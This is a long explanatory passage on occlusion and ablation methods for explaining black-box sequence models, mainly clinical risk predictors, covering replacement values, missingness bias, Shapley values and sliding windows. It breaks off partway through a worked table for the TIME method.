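# Occlusion and ablation methods for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence models

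## Sequential risk models and explanation by removal

Occlusion and ablation methods explain a trained model's output by removing part of the input, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. Suppose a hospital's model estimates a patient's risk of kidney injury at 30%, and the estimate drops to 22% when an analyst removes one prescription from the record. The prescription then accounts, in some sense, for eight percentage points of the estimated risk, but most of the difficulty with these methods lies in saying exactly what that means.

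Researchers developed occlusion and ablation methods on tabular data, images and text. They have since applied these methods to medical records, where the most accurate models are often too complex to explain by inspecting their internal values.

### What the models read and return

A sequential risk model takes a time-ordered history and returns the probability of a future event. The history can be almost any ordered data. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, reviewed explanation methods for networks applied to text, vital signs, DNA and GPS traces from cars, and their definition covers sequences with one or many values per time step.

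A hypothetical patient is a 61-year-old woman on a surgical ward. Her record contains a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes from 2015, a prescription for the painkiller ibuprofen from last week, and three recent blood tests for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The results rise from 0.9 to 1.1 to 1.4 mg/dL. The diagnosis and the prescription are event codes, which are single recorded items with dates. The creatinine results are time-varying measurements because their values depend on when they were taken. Her sex and year of birth are static features, which are the same at every time step. The model uses all of this to return one number, such as a 0.30 probability of acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) within 48 hours.

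Most sequential risk models are recurrent networks or transformers. A recurrent network reads the history one entry at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state, which it updates from the previous summary and the new entry: hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). The 2015 diagnosis can therefore affect today's risk only through the chain of updates since 2015. A common variant, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), uses gates to control how much of the old summary survives each update. A transformer treats each event code as a token, like a word in a sentence, and represents it as a list of numbers. Its attention layers update each token's numbers with a weighted mix of those of other tokens, so an old diagnosis can affect the output directly. In both designs, an item's effect depends on the items around it, so neither has a single coefficient for ibuprofen that a reader could look up, as a simple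 linear risk score would.

Models also differ in how often they make a prediction. Some return a single probability for the whole history, for instance at admission. Others return a new one at every time step, pₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ), using only what the record held by then. Most of the kidney-injury studies covered by the review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* used single-prediction models. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an exception in 2019, a recurrent network built on the records of 703,782 adult patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The network updated its risk estimate with each six-hour block of a patient's history. It predicted 55.8% of all inpatient episodes of acute kidney injury, and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis, up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alerts for every true one. Tomašev, Baur and colleagues (2021) set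 out a general workflow for building models of this kind in *Use of deep learning to develop continuous-risk models for adverse event prediction*.

### Black-box access, and local and global explanations

Removing inputs requires only black-box access to a model, meaning that the analyst can submit any input and see the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) cites this as the advantage of occlusion over methods that need the model's structure, weights or gradients (the rates at which the output changes under tiny changes to the input). A hospital could therefore examine a purchased model whose internals it could not see, and could use the same procedure on a recurrent network and a transformer. It would still need to be able to submit altered records and see the predicted probability. If the software showed only "alert" or "no alert", removal would identify only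 the items whose absence moves the risk across the alert threshold.

*Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) sorts the methods it surveys by whether their explanations are local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a woman's predicted risk tonight is 0.30. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole set of patients, such as which codes it relies on most across the hospital.

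Local and global explanations often call for different data. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) states that a local explanation, as it defines the term, concerns only the label the model gave and not prediction error. An analyst can therefore explain the 0.30 without knowing whether the woman's kidneys failed. Many global methods measure how much worse the model's predictions become when a feature is missing, which requires knowing every patient's outcome. An analyst can also build a global ranking by averaging local scores, though the ranking then depends on which patients are included in the average.

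### The removal score

The basic quantity is a subtraction. Write f(x) for the model's output on the full history x, and compare it with the output when item j is missing:

removal score of j = f(x) − f(x without j)

If removing the ibuprofen prescription lowers the invented patient's predicted risk from 0.30 to 0.22, the prescription's score is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08. If deleting a record of intravenous fluids raises the risk to 0.33, that record's score is 0.30 − 0.33 = −0.03. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) gives the standard interpretation, in which a positive score means that the feature counted towards the outcome and a negative score means that it counted against it, so removing it makes the model more confident of the outcome. A score near zero is harder to interpret, since the model may ignore the item or the same information may appear elsewhere in the record.

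For a history of 400 items, the calculation takes 401 runs of the model, one on the full record and one for each item removed.

The term "x without j" in the formula can be hard to evaluate because few classifiers can accept an unknown value directly, as *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* notes. If the inputs are event codes, the analyst can delete the token and submit a shorter string. Deleting a feature from a trained model's input is called ablation, in the sense most relevant to explaining predictions. If the network requires a creatinine value in every block, the analyst must instead replace the 1.4 with another value, such as zero, an average or the last earlier result. Hiding part of the input behind a replacement value is called occlusion. Both methods compute the score by the same subtraction, but the occlusion score also depends on the choice of replacement value,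 which the formula does not show.

### Where the idea came from

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the reasoning behind removal-based explanation to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that match in every respect but one and attributes any difference in the result to that respect. The method suits computer models unusually well because the analyst can hold the rest of the input fixed, which no doctor can do with a patient.

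Explanation by removal was used in computing before today's neural networks. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* credits Suermondt, in 1992, with scoring the omission of a single feature by cross-entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It also cites Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who in 2008 left features out of the input to several types of trained classifier, including small neural networks. They scored the effect in three ways, including the difference of probabilities defined above.

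Statisticians had meanwhile developed a global version. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the cases. The cases left out of a tree's sample are called its "out-of-bag" cases. In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the out-of-bag cases, ran those cases down the trees, and recorded the percentage rise in misclassified cases. In one example, the task was to tell Republicans from Democrats using the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled the error. This procedure, the permutation test, breaks the link between a variable and everything else about the case without truly removing the variable.

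The word "occlusion" comes from work on images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" because a ball was still in view. This network relied more on the object than on the background.

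Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, extended the procedure to sequences. They trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, to grade the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, then erased one word at a time. A word's score is the relative change in S when the word is erased, (S without the word − S) / S, where S is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct grade. (The published formula reverses the subtraction, but the published scores fit only this order.) For one of the LSTMs, "masterpiece" scored 104, averaged over the test sentences that contain it. Other words had negative scores, meaning that the network did better without them. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence with a negative grade, the word "revelatory" scored −0.90. The network had evidently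 given the praise too much weight and the "but" too little. Li and colleagues used such cases to find the kinds of sentence that the network got wrong, which requires knowing the correct answers.

### Three choices behind every removal method

By 2020 there were dozens of methods of this general type, with different names and little agreement on how they were related. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, showed that three choices are enough to specify 26 of them:

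- how the method removes features from the model;
- which behaviour of the model it explains, such as a single prediction or the error over a data set;
- how it summarizes each feature's influence, for instance by removing features one at a time.

The first choice can be stated exactly as a subset function F(x, S), where S is the set of features that remain. The output of F may depend only on the features in S, so two patients who agree on those features must get the same output. When S contains every feature, F must equal the original model f. The removal score for feature j is F(x, all features) − F(x, all features except j). Many different functions F satisfy both conditions for the same f. For example, one replaces the missing values with zeros, and another averages the output over a range of possible values. A single trained model can therefore yield many different removal scores for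 the same item in the same record, all correctly calculated.

Five familiar methods show how the choices combine.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Replace with zeros | One prediction | Remove one feature at a time |
| PredDiff | Average over values that fit the rest of the input | One prediction | Remove one feature at a time |
| Permutation test | Average over values from other cases | Error over a data set | Remove one feature at a time |
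| Feature ablation (LOCO) | Train a separate model without the feature | Error over a data set | Remove one feature at a time |
| SHAP | Average over values, with or without regard to the rest of the input | One prediction | Shapley value, an average over many combinations of features |

Occlusion and PredDiff differ only in how they remove a feature, as do the permutation test and LOCO ("leave one covariate out"). Occlusion and SHAP differ in both their replacement values and their averaging, so when they disagree about a patient, the disagreement alone does not show which difference caused it. In practice, the framework lets an analyst change one choice while keeping the others fixed. In *Explaining by Removing*, the longer version of the work, Covert and colleagues combined the choices freely to build more than 60 new methods.

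The framework excludes methods that do not remove anything, such as reading off a transformer's attention weights. It also assumes a fixed list of features, which a medical history does not come with. Before making any of the three choices, the analyst has to decide what counts as a feature, such as one ibuprofen prescription, every ibuprofen prescription, or everything that happened last week.

### Three meanings of "ablation"

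In the table, "feature ablation" has a different meaning from the one used so far, which often causes confusion. An analyst who deletes ibuprofen from the input of a trained model measures how much that model depends on it. LOCO trains a second model on data without ibuprofen and measures how much accuracy is lost when the information was never available. Di Martino and Delmastro describe feature ablation as measuring the change in prediction error "when removing a given feature", which fits either procedure.

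Removing an input from a trained model and retraining the model without it can give very different answers about how much that input matters. In another of their experiments, Li and colleagues trained networks to label words by part of speech and other properties. The input for each word was a list of 50 numbers from GloVe, a standard set of word representations. When they set one number at a time to zero in the trained networks, the 31st dominated almost every task. When they dropped that number and retrained, the 26th became dominant instead. When they dropped both and retrained, accuracy did not fall.

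A third meaning of "ablation" is removing part of the model itself rather than part of its input. In the same paper as their grey-square experiment, Zeiler and Fergus removed layers from an eight-layer image network, trained each reduced version from scratch and compared the "top-5 error", the share of images whose true label was not among the network's five best guesses. The error rose from 18.1% for the full network to 22.1% without two middle layers, 22.4% without two of the last layers, and 50.1% without all four. They concluded that the network's depth mattered more than any one section of it. Such results help engineers design networks, but they don't show which part of a photograph led to a given label.

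DeepMind's kidney-injury study reports occlusion and ablation experiments in separate supplements. In the occlusion analysis, the researchers hid inputs from the trained models to estimate the importance of individual clinical features, such as blood tests and diagnoses. In the ablation study, they removed components of the network, trained each simplified version fully and compared its accuracy with the original's on validation data to learn which parts of the design improved the predictions.

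## What the model sees in place of the removed data

A removal score compares the real patient with an altered one, so it depends on the value that replaces the removed data. The 61-year-old woman on the surgical ward had a latest creatinine result of 1.4 mg/dL. Suppose that, with the rest of her record unchanged, the model's predicted risk equals 0.02 + 0.20 × (latest creatinine). Her predicted risk is then 0.30, as before. Three common replacements for her creatinine result each give a different removal score.

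| Replacement | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Predicted risk | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Average on the ward | 1.6 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Her last earlier result | 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

A few patients with failing kidneys pull up the ward's average. In this model the score equals 0.20 × (1.4 − replacement value), so it is negative when the replacement exceeds 1.4. All three scores are correct. They compare the woman with someone who has no creatinine in her blood, with the average patient on the ward, and with herself before the latest test.

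### Zero, the average and the last earlier value

Zero is the easiest replacement to program, and *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) describes a series of zeros as the default in most explanation frameworks. Zero is realistic for a yes-or-no event code, where it means that the event did not happen, as is true for many patients, but no living patient has a creatinine level of zero. Replacing values with zero also favours variables whose values are far from zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this objection about images, where a zero baseline confuses "important to the model" with "not equal to zero".

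Many programs first standardize each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) points out that replacing a standardized value with zero amounts to replacing it with the sample mean. Setting the woman's creatinine to zero would therefore give it a score of 0.28 on raw data and −0.04 on standardized data. Readers of a study that used "zero occlusion" can't interpret its scores without knowing how the researchers scaled the inputs.

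Replacing a value with the population mean measures how much this patient's difference from the average affects the prediction. If the patient's creatinine is exactly average, creatinine gets a score of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. The mean may also be a value that no real case has. If the record codes sex as 0 or 1, the mean is a number in between, and the average photograph in ImageNet, a standard image collection, is a uniform grey. Using the median avoids some of these values but still ignores the rest of the patient's record.

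Substituting the last earlier value measures only what the newest result added to the prediction. That suits ward staff watching for deterioration, since the woman's score of 0.06 reflects her rise from 1.1 to 1.4. It works badly for a stable abnormality. If a patient's creatinine has stood at 4.0 for a week, each new result of 4.0 scores zero even when the model's high risk estimate depends on that level. A first measurement has no earlier value to substitute.

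Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, used a similar method to test explanations of intensive-care models. They replaced each removed measurement with the patient's nearest value in time for the same variable, and compared this with substituting the training-set median and with deleting the event. They chose the nearest value as their main strategy because they judged it closest to a realistic clinical alternative. The nearest value can come after the removed one. This does no harm when a model makes one prediction from a completed 48-hour record, as theirs did, but it would give future information to a model that updates its risk estimate every few hours.

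### Sweeping the value instead of choosing one

An analyst can also try many replacement values and record how much the output changes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Occlusion enhanced pan-cancer classification via deep learning* with an LSTM that uses gene activity to sort tissue samples into 28 classes, such as "breast cancer" and "breast normal". The input sequence is a list of genes, not a time series. The dataset had 3,524 samples.

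Zhao and colleagues lowered the activity of each gene in a reference sample step by step to zero. They also raised it, in steps of a tenth of its original level, until it passed twice the level of the sample's most active gene. They ran the trained network on every altered sample and took the difference between the highest and lowest prediction scores for the sample's class. The gene's occlusion score for a class is the average of these differences over the reference samples. In their illustration, BRCA1, a gene known for its link to breast cancer, scores 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.048 for lung cancer.

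A sweep can detect an effect that a single replacement would miss, for instance when the replacement is close to the original value. However, the score is a maximum minus a minimum, so it is never negative and can't show whether high activity counts for or against a class. Widening the sweep can raise the score but never lower it. Zhao and colleagues deliberately included biologically impossible activity levels, calling the results "imaginary" samples and a vital part of the simulation. For a gene that is normally almost silent, most of the sweep lies in this imaginary range, so the score may mainly reflect how the network behaves there.

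The ranking did find useful genes. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the network on the top-ranked third, accuracy rose from 96.59% to 98.30% according to their main text, or from 94.03% to 97.59% according to their comparison table. But they had computed the scores on validation samples, which may have inflated the result. In a separate comparison, selecting genes by the difference in median activity between classes, a simpler method, reached 96.73%, against 97.51% for occlusion. The gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

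*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) describes a sweep over a more conservative range of replacement constants, from −2 to 2 on standardized series. Each replacement value is therefore within two standard deviations of the mean, but the altered series as a whole may still be unlike anything in the training data.

### "Missing" markers and deleted events

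The analyst can replace the removed data with a marker that means "missing" instead of with another value. In *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*, Badger (2022) trained small networks on table rows written as strings of characters, and occluded characters by replacing them with a special one. Badger argues that the special character must not occur anywhere else in the data, because a familiar one would add information of its own. However, the model never learned during training how to respond to an unfamiliar marker.

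Developers can prevent this by hiding random inputs during training. Covert and colleagues give the example of INVASE, a method whose model learns to treat zeros as missing values. With the usual training objective for classifiers, the model's output approximates the probability of the outcome given only the remaining features. An analyst examining a purchased model can't add this step.

Event codes can be deleted outright, so the model receives the record as if the entry had never been made. The analyst still has to decide whether to change the dates of later events. Suppose a patient has visits in January, March and June, and the analyst deletes the one in March. If the June visit keeps its date, the record shows no visits for five months. The June illness appears sooner than it occurred if the analyst shifts later events earlier to close the gap. If a transformer numbers its tokens by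 their order, deleting one entry also renumbers all later ones, even when the dates stay fixed.

The intervals between events can matter a great deal to a model. Sood (2021), in *Interpreting Black-Box Models using Hierarchical and Temporal Feature Abstractions*, erased groups of inputs from an LSTM that predicts asthma attacks. Sood measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has an attack above a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. Erasing the intervals left an AUROC of 0.696, while erasing the demographic data left 0.753. If deleting a diagnosis also changes an interval, the removal score mixes the two effects.

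Deletion can cause a different problem when the model identifies an input by its position. Badger found that if a table row simply skips an empty field, the network can no longer match the later characters to their columns. Filling the empty field with placeholder characters solved the problem and lowered test errors.

### When a missing test is itself a sign

In medical records, a missing entry carries information. Doctors order tests because they suspect something, so a patient with no test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, probably showed no sign of a heart attack. A model can learn from whether a test was ordered as well as from its result.

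The fact that a test was ordered and the test's result can have opposite effects on a prediction. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.05 for a patient with no troponin test and 0.06 for the same patient with a normal result. If the normal result is replaced with the average among tested patients, which is raised by a few who had heart attacks, the model predicts 0.12. Deleting the whole entry gives the normal result a score of 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01, because the suspicion implied by the test raises the predicted risk slightly more than the normal result lowers it. Replacing only the value gives a score of 0.06 − 0.12 = −0.06. The deletion score measures the combined effect of the test and its result, while the replacement score measures the effect of the result given that someone ordered the test.

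With every feature erased, Sood's asthma model still had an AUROC of 0.537, slightly better than guessing. Sood's likely explanation is that erasing the contents left the number of events in each history intact, and that how many encounters a patient has had is associated with the risk of an attack.

Some networks also receive a mask, a yes-or-no input for each measurement that shows whether the result is real or filled in. If an analyst replaces a creatinine result but leaves its mask at "yes", the value is hidden but the input still shows that the test was done. Sood put measurements and their masks in the same groups when analysing a model of deaths in intensive care, so that one removal could cover both.

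### Borrowed and simulated values

Any single replacement value is somewhat arbitrary, so some methods average the model's output over many. The simplest source is other patients, as in Breiman's permutation test. For a single patient, the prediction without the removed features is

F(kept features) = average of f(kept features, removed features borrowed from other patients).

Covert and colleagues note that the standard SHAP software, by default, estimates how the prediction would change if the model had a random patient's value instead of the real one. For time series, Sood swaps a whole window, giving one patient another's creatinine results for the same hours. This preserves the natural rise and fall within the window, but the borrowed results may contradict the rest of the record.

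Simulated values are meant to avoid the contradiction. The analyst averages only over values that fit the features that remain:

F(kept features) = average of f over patients who share the kept features.

For the woman with diabetes, whose earlier creatinine results were 0.9 and 1.1, a simulator might generate values between 0.9 and 1.5 for the latest one. The score then measures how much the real result moved the prediction beyond what the rest of her history already implied. Covert and colleagues argue that simulating the missing value from the rest of the record is the only form of removal consistent with the standard rules of probability. If a model's output is a probability, its output with one fact unknown should be the average of its outputs over the values that fact could take, weighted by how likely each value is.

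Nobody has enough patients with the same long history to compute that average, so analysts need a second model to generate the values, and its errors affect the scores. FIT and WinIT, two methods for time series, replace removed data with simulated values, but fixed values are still common. *GRAIL* (2026) criticizes several well-known time-series methods for using a fixed, unrealistic value and proposes a generator that simulates each removed region instead.

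### Patients who could not exist

Most replacements can produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. If an analyst deletes the diabetes code from the record of someone on insulin, the model receives a record of a patient on insulin without diabetes. Hospitals give insulin to some people without diabetes, for instance to lower high potassium, but a training set may contain very few of them. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) notes that shuffling pregnancy status would have a model assess pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives further examples of what shuffling can produce, including retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

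Training fits a model to real patients and puts almost no constraint on its output for impossible ones. Hooker and Mentch measured the consequences with simulated data, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features all had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Shuffling should have ranked the five equally. With random forests and neural networks, it ranked the two correlated features above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. With linear models it ranked the features correctly, because a linear model behaves the same way outside the data as inside. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that is normal in work with health records.

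*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) describes a similar problem in images, which it calls missingness bias. When the researchers blacked out random squares of photographs, a standard image network increasingly labelled them "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. They also tested LIME, a method that scores image regions by switching them on and off, with eight different replacement colours. The top-ranked regions for different colours agreed hardly more than random rankings would.

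An image transformer largely kept its original predictions when the tokens for hidden parts of an image were dropped. This result favours deleting data over replacing it with filler values, but it applies only partly to medical records. Deleting an entry from a medical history leaves what looks like the complete history of a different patient, whereas a photograph with a piece missing is still recognizably incomplete and its remaining tokens keep their positions.

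Jain and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by retraining their image network with half of each picture hidden at random, though the analyst is then explaining a new network. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, keep the original model and correct its output. They collect pairs of complete and partly hidden inputs, then fit a linear adjustment to the model's class scores so that the predictions on hidden inputs match those on complete ones. This correction takes little compute, and on medical images, exam questions and tables of patient data it often reduced the bias more than retraining did. They also found that a model's built-in support for missing values can worsen the bias, as it did for a popular tree-based model on two medical datasets.

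However, their measure of bias has a weakness for clinical use. It compares how often the model predicts each class before and after the removal, and counts any change as bias. But a model for a rare disease should predict "healthy" more often when it has less evidence, so the correction may also suppress some appropriate changes in its predictions.

Borgonovo and colleagues predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained. To keep the new values in range, they first transform each feature to follow a normal distribution, then convert it back after shuffling. In an example with two features correlated at 0.95, the new points stayed within the region covered by the real data. Their guarantee holds when a normal distribution can describe the dependence between the transformed features. This assumption is more natural for blood tests than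 for thousands of yes-or-no event codes.

Sood suggests shuffling related features together, which preserves their relationship with each other. In a worked example with two highly correlated features that the model relies on, shuffling either one alone gives an importance of 0.126, while shuffling both together gives 3.168. This shows that the pair matters, but not how much each feature contributes. Sood prefers this method to simulated values, which usually take too much computation to calculate exactly and can change a feature's score when other correlated features are added to the model.

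### True to the model or true to the data

The remaining disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Some researchers accept altered records that no real patient could have, because they want to know how the model responds to each input separately. Others keep every altered record realistic, although this can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses.

A small example shows the advantages and drawbacks of each side. Of 100 patients, 80 have neither a diabetes code nor an insulin prescription, 10 have only the code and 10 have both. Model A predicts a risk of 0.30 for anyone on insulin and 0.10 for everyone else. Model B predicts 0.30 for anyone with both insulin and the code, and 0.10 for everyone else. The models agree on all 100 patients because they differ only for a patient with insulin and no code, and none of the 100 fits that description. The removal scores for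 a patient with both entries are as follows.

| Method | Feature removed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Insulin | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Deletion | Diabetes code | 0 | 0.20 |
| Borrowed values | Insulin | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Borrowed values | Diabetes code | 0 | 0.16 |
| Simulated values | Insulin | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Simulated values | Diabetes code | 0 | 0 |

Deletion and borrowed values correctly show that Model B uses the diabetes code and Model A does not. But everyone on insulin has the code, so B's score of 0.16 comes entirely from its output for patients who do not exist. Simulated values avoid such patients because the simulator always puts the code back, but they also make the two models look identical. Insulin's score falls to 0.10 because half of the patients with the code take insulin, so the code alone implies an expected risk of 0.20.

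Trained models can behave like model B. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on data in which only one of two correlated features affected the outcome. The forests' predictions followed that feature where there were data, but depended on both features elsewhere.

In the table, simulated values give Model A's unused diabetes code a score of zero. They always give an unused feature zero when the analyst removes one feature at a time and keeps all the others. Unused features gain credit when the method also considers what a feature reveals about the prediction while others are missing, as the Shapley value does. Model A's average prediction over the 100 patients is 0.12. Learning that a patient has the diabetes code raises the expected prediction to 0.20 if nothing else is known, but adds nothing if the insulin prescription is already known. The code's Shapley value is the average of 0.08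 and 0, or 0.04, and insulin receives the remaining 0.14. With borrowed values, the code would receive nothing and insulin the full 0.18.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under simulated values because it correlates with the inputs. It received no credit under borrowed values.

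Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and illustrate each side with an experiment. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their averages, one after another. Following the ranking from borrowed values lowered the predicted odds of default much faster. This result is almost guaranteed because, for a linear model, the borrowed-value score is exactly the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the change the test measures. The test is still relevant, since a rejected applicant needs to know which changes would alter this particular model's prediction.

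In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the rest. Simulated values recovered more of the 40 true genes than borrowed values did, because they passed some credit to the genes without weight. The researchers then trained a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and borrowed values recovered more of the true genes than they had with the sparse model. Part of the advantage of simulated values therefore came from compensating for an unsuitable model.

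Later work has largely kept this division. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends borrowed values for explaining a model and simulated values for exploring relationships in the data, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice in the same terms. This division favors deletion or borrowed values for a hospital checking which entries drive a purchased model's alerts, though some scores may then rest on impossible patients. Sridhar and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could exploit this weakness by building a model that appears unbiased on altered inputs, which hides its use of race or gender. Chen and colleagues point out that simulated values can help when a developer has excluded a sensitive feature but the model reconstructs it from others. The excluded feature can still receive credit, although a simple check of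 correlations may reveal the same thing.

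## How much of the history is removed, and when the effect is measured

The amount of data an analyst removes can change a removal score as much as the replacement value does. Suppose a patient's heart rate has been 120 at each of the last six hourly readings, and the analyst replaces readings with 80. One model predicts a risk of 0.10 + 0.005 × (average of the six readings − 80). Another uses the highest of the six readings instead of their average. Both predict 0.30. Removing a single reading lowers the first model's prediction by 0.033 and leaves the second's unchanged, because five readings of 120 remain. Removing all six lowers both predictions by 0.20. An analyst who saw only the single-reading scores could wrongly conclude that the second model doesn't use heart rate, when two thirds of its predicted risk depends on it.

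### Units of removal

The unit also determines how many times the analyst has to run the model. The counts below are for one patient with 30 variables recorded hourly for 48 hours.

| Unit removed | What the score measures | Altered records to run |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement | What one reading adds to all the others | 1,440 |
| A six-hour window of one variable | The effect of one stretch of its course | 240 |
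| A whole variable | Everything the model takes from it | 30 |
| Every occurrence of a code | The effect of having the code in the history at all | One per distinct code |
| The order of the values | The effect of their sequence, with the values kept | Several shuffles per variable |

For event codes, the choice is usually between deleting one entry and deleting all entries of the same kind. If a record contains four ibuprofen prescriptions and the model responds to whether any are present, deleting one has no effect and deleting all four has the full effect. The scores for a palliative-care model covered in the next section come from deleting every occurrence of a code, so they describe the code as a whole and can't show which entry mattered.

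### Sliding a window along the record

A window is a compromise between one reading and a whole variable. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*, adapted Zeiler and Fergus's grey square to sequences. They trained an LSTM to sort single heartbeats into four classes, such as normal and paced (triggered by a pacemaker), using 89,670 heartbeats from 47 patients. Each heartbeat is a series of 216 voltages. Their procedure has five steps:

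1. Choose a width w and a replacement value. For their main numerical comparison on heartbeats they used 25 time steps and zero.
2. Place the window at the start of the heartbeat, replace the values inside it, run the network and record its score for the correct class.
3. Move the window along by a fixed distance, the stride, and repeat until it has passed the end. Their stride was one step. At both ends they shortened the window, so that every time step was hidden equally often.
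4. For each time step, add up the scores from all the runs in which that step was visible.
5. Rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1 and draw them over the heartbeat.

Step 4 adds up the scores from the runs that left a time step visible. Ranking time steps from the highest of these totals to the lowest gives the same order as ranking them from the lowest total to the highest over the runs that hid them, because the scores from all runs have a fixed sum and every time step is hidden in the same number of runs. Step 5 discards the size of the effect, so the most important point in every heartbeat has a value of 1, even if hiding it barely changed the network's score.

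With a stride of one, the procedure needs 216 + 25 − 1 = 240 runs per heartbeat. A stride of 25 would need only nine, but an important wave could then be split between two windows. For a record with many variables, the analyst either hides each variable separately, which multiplies the number of runs by the number of variables, or hides the same hours in all of them at once.

Overlapping windows also blur the result. Suppose the network relies on a single time step and each window covers w steps. A neighbour d steps away shares w − d of its w windows with that step, so it receives (w − d)/w as much credit. With a width of 25, a step that the network ignores gets 80% as much credit as an important step five steps away. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby saw this blurring on a second task, in which an LSTM read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. A width of 10 produced overly long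 important regions, while a width of 2 missed many features that seemed important. They tried seven widths from 2 to 50 and chose one by eye.

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby compared the results with medical knowledge with the help of a cardiologist. Occlusion correctly marked the wide S-wave typical of right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. For paced heartbeats, it marked the transition between two later waves, while a learned mask, which uses optimization to choose the region to hide, marked the pacemaker's spike. When they applied the same techniques to intensive-care records with many variables, the pictures were too convoluted to interpret.

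Medical knowledge can sometimes suggest the width. Levy, Álvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning for obstructive sleep apnea diagnosis based on single channel oximetry*, trained a network to estimate how often a sleeper's breathing stops or becomes shallow, using only overnight blood-oxygen readings. They replaced 120 seconds at a time with the recording's mean, because one or a few apnea events last roughly that long, and scored each segment by the change in the predicted number of events per hour. In one of their three examples, the network relied on a stretch with several apnea events in which a rule-based detector had found no drop in oxygen. Few conditions have such a characteristic duration. For example, nobody knows how many hours of falling blood pressure a model needs as input to predict shock.

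### Searching for the window: TIME

Sood and Craven (2022), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, search for the window instead of fixing its width. Their method, TIME, is global and measures how much a model's average error rises when the analyst swaps or shuffles data. It runs three tests on each variable:

- To test the whole variable, it gives each patient another patient's entire series.
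- To test a window, it swaps only the values inside the window.
- To test the order, it shuffles each patient's own values within the window.

The search for the window first finds the longest stretch at the start of the series that can be swapped while raising the error by less than a small fraction of the whole variable's effect. It then does the same at the end of the series, and the important window is what remains between the two stretches. The fraction is (1 − γ)/2, where the analyst chooses γ between 0 and 1. Each search repeatedly halves the range of possible boundaries, so a series of 48 time steps takes about six trials at each end.

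Sood demonstrates the search on a series of four time steps, adapted from the example of two highly correlated features. Only the first two steps matter. Swapping all four steps raises the error by 3.24. With γ = 0.95, the search can discard a stretch if its effect is below 0.025 × 3.24 = 0.081.

| Steps swapped | Rise in error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.168 | Too large to discard |
| 1 | 0.126 | Too large to discard |
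| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.126 | Too large to discard |
| 3 and 4 | −0.072 | Discard |

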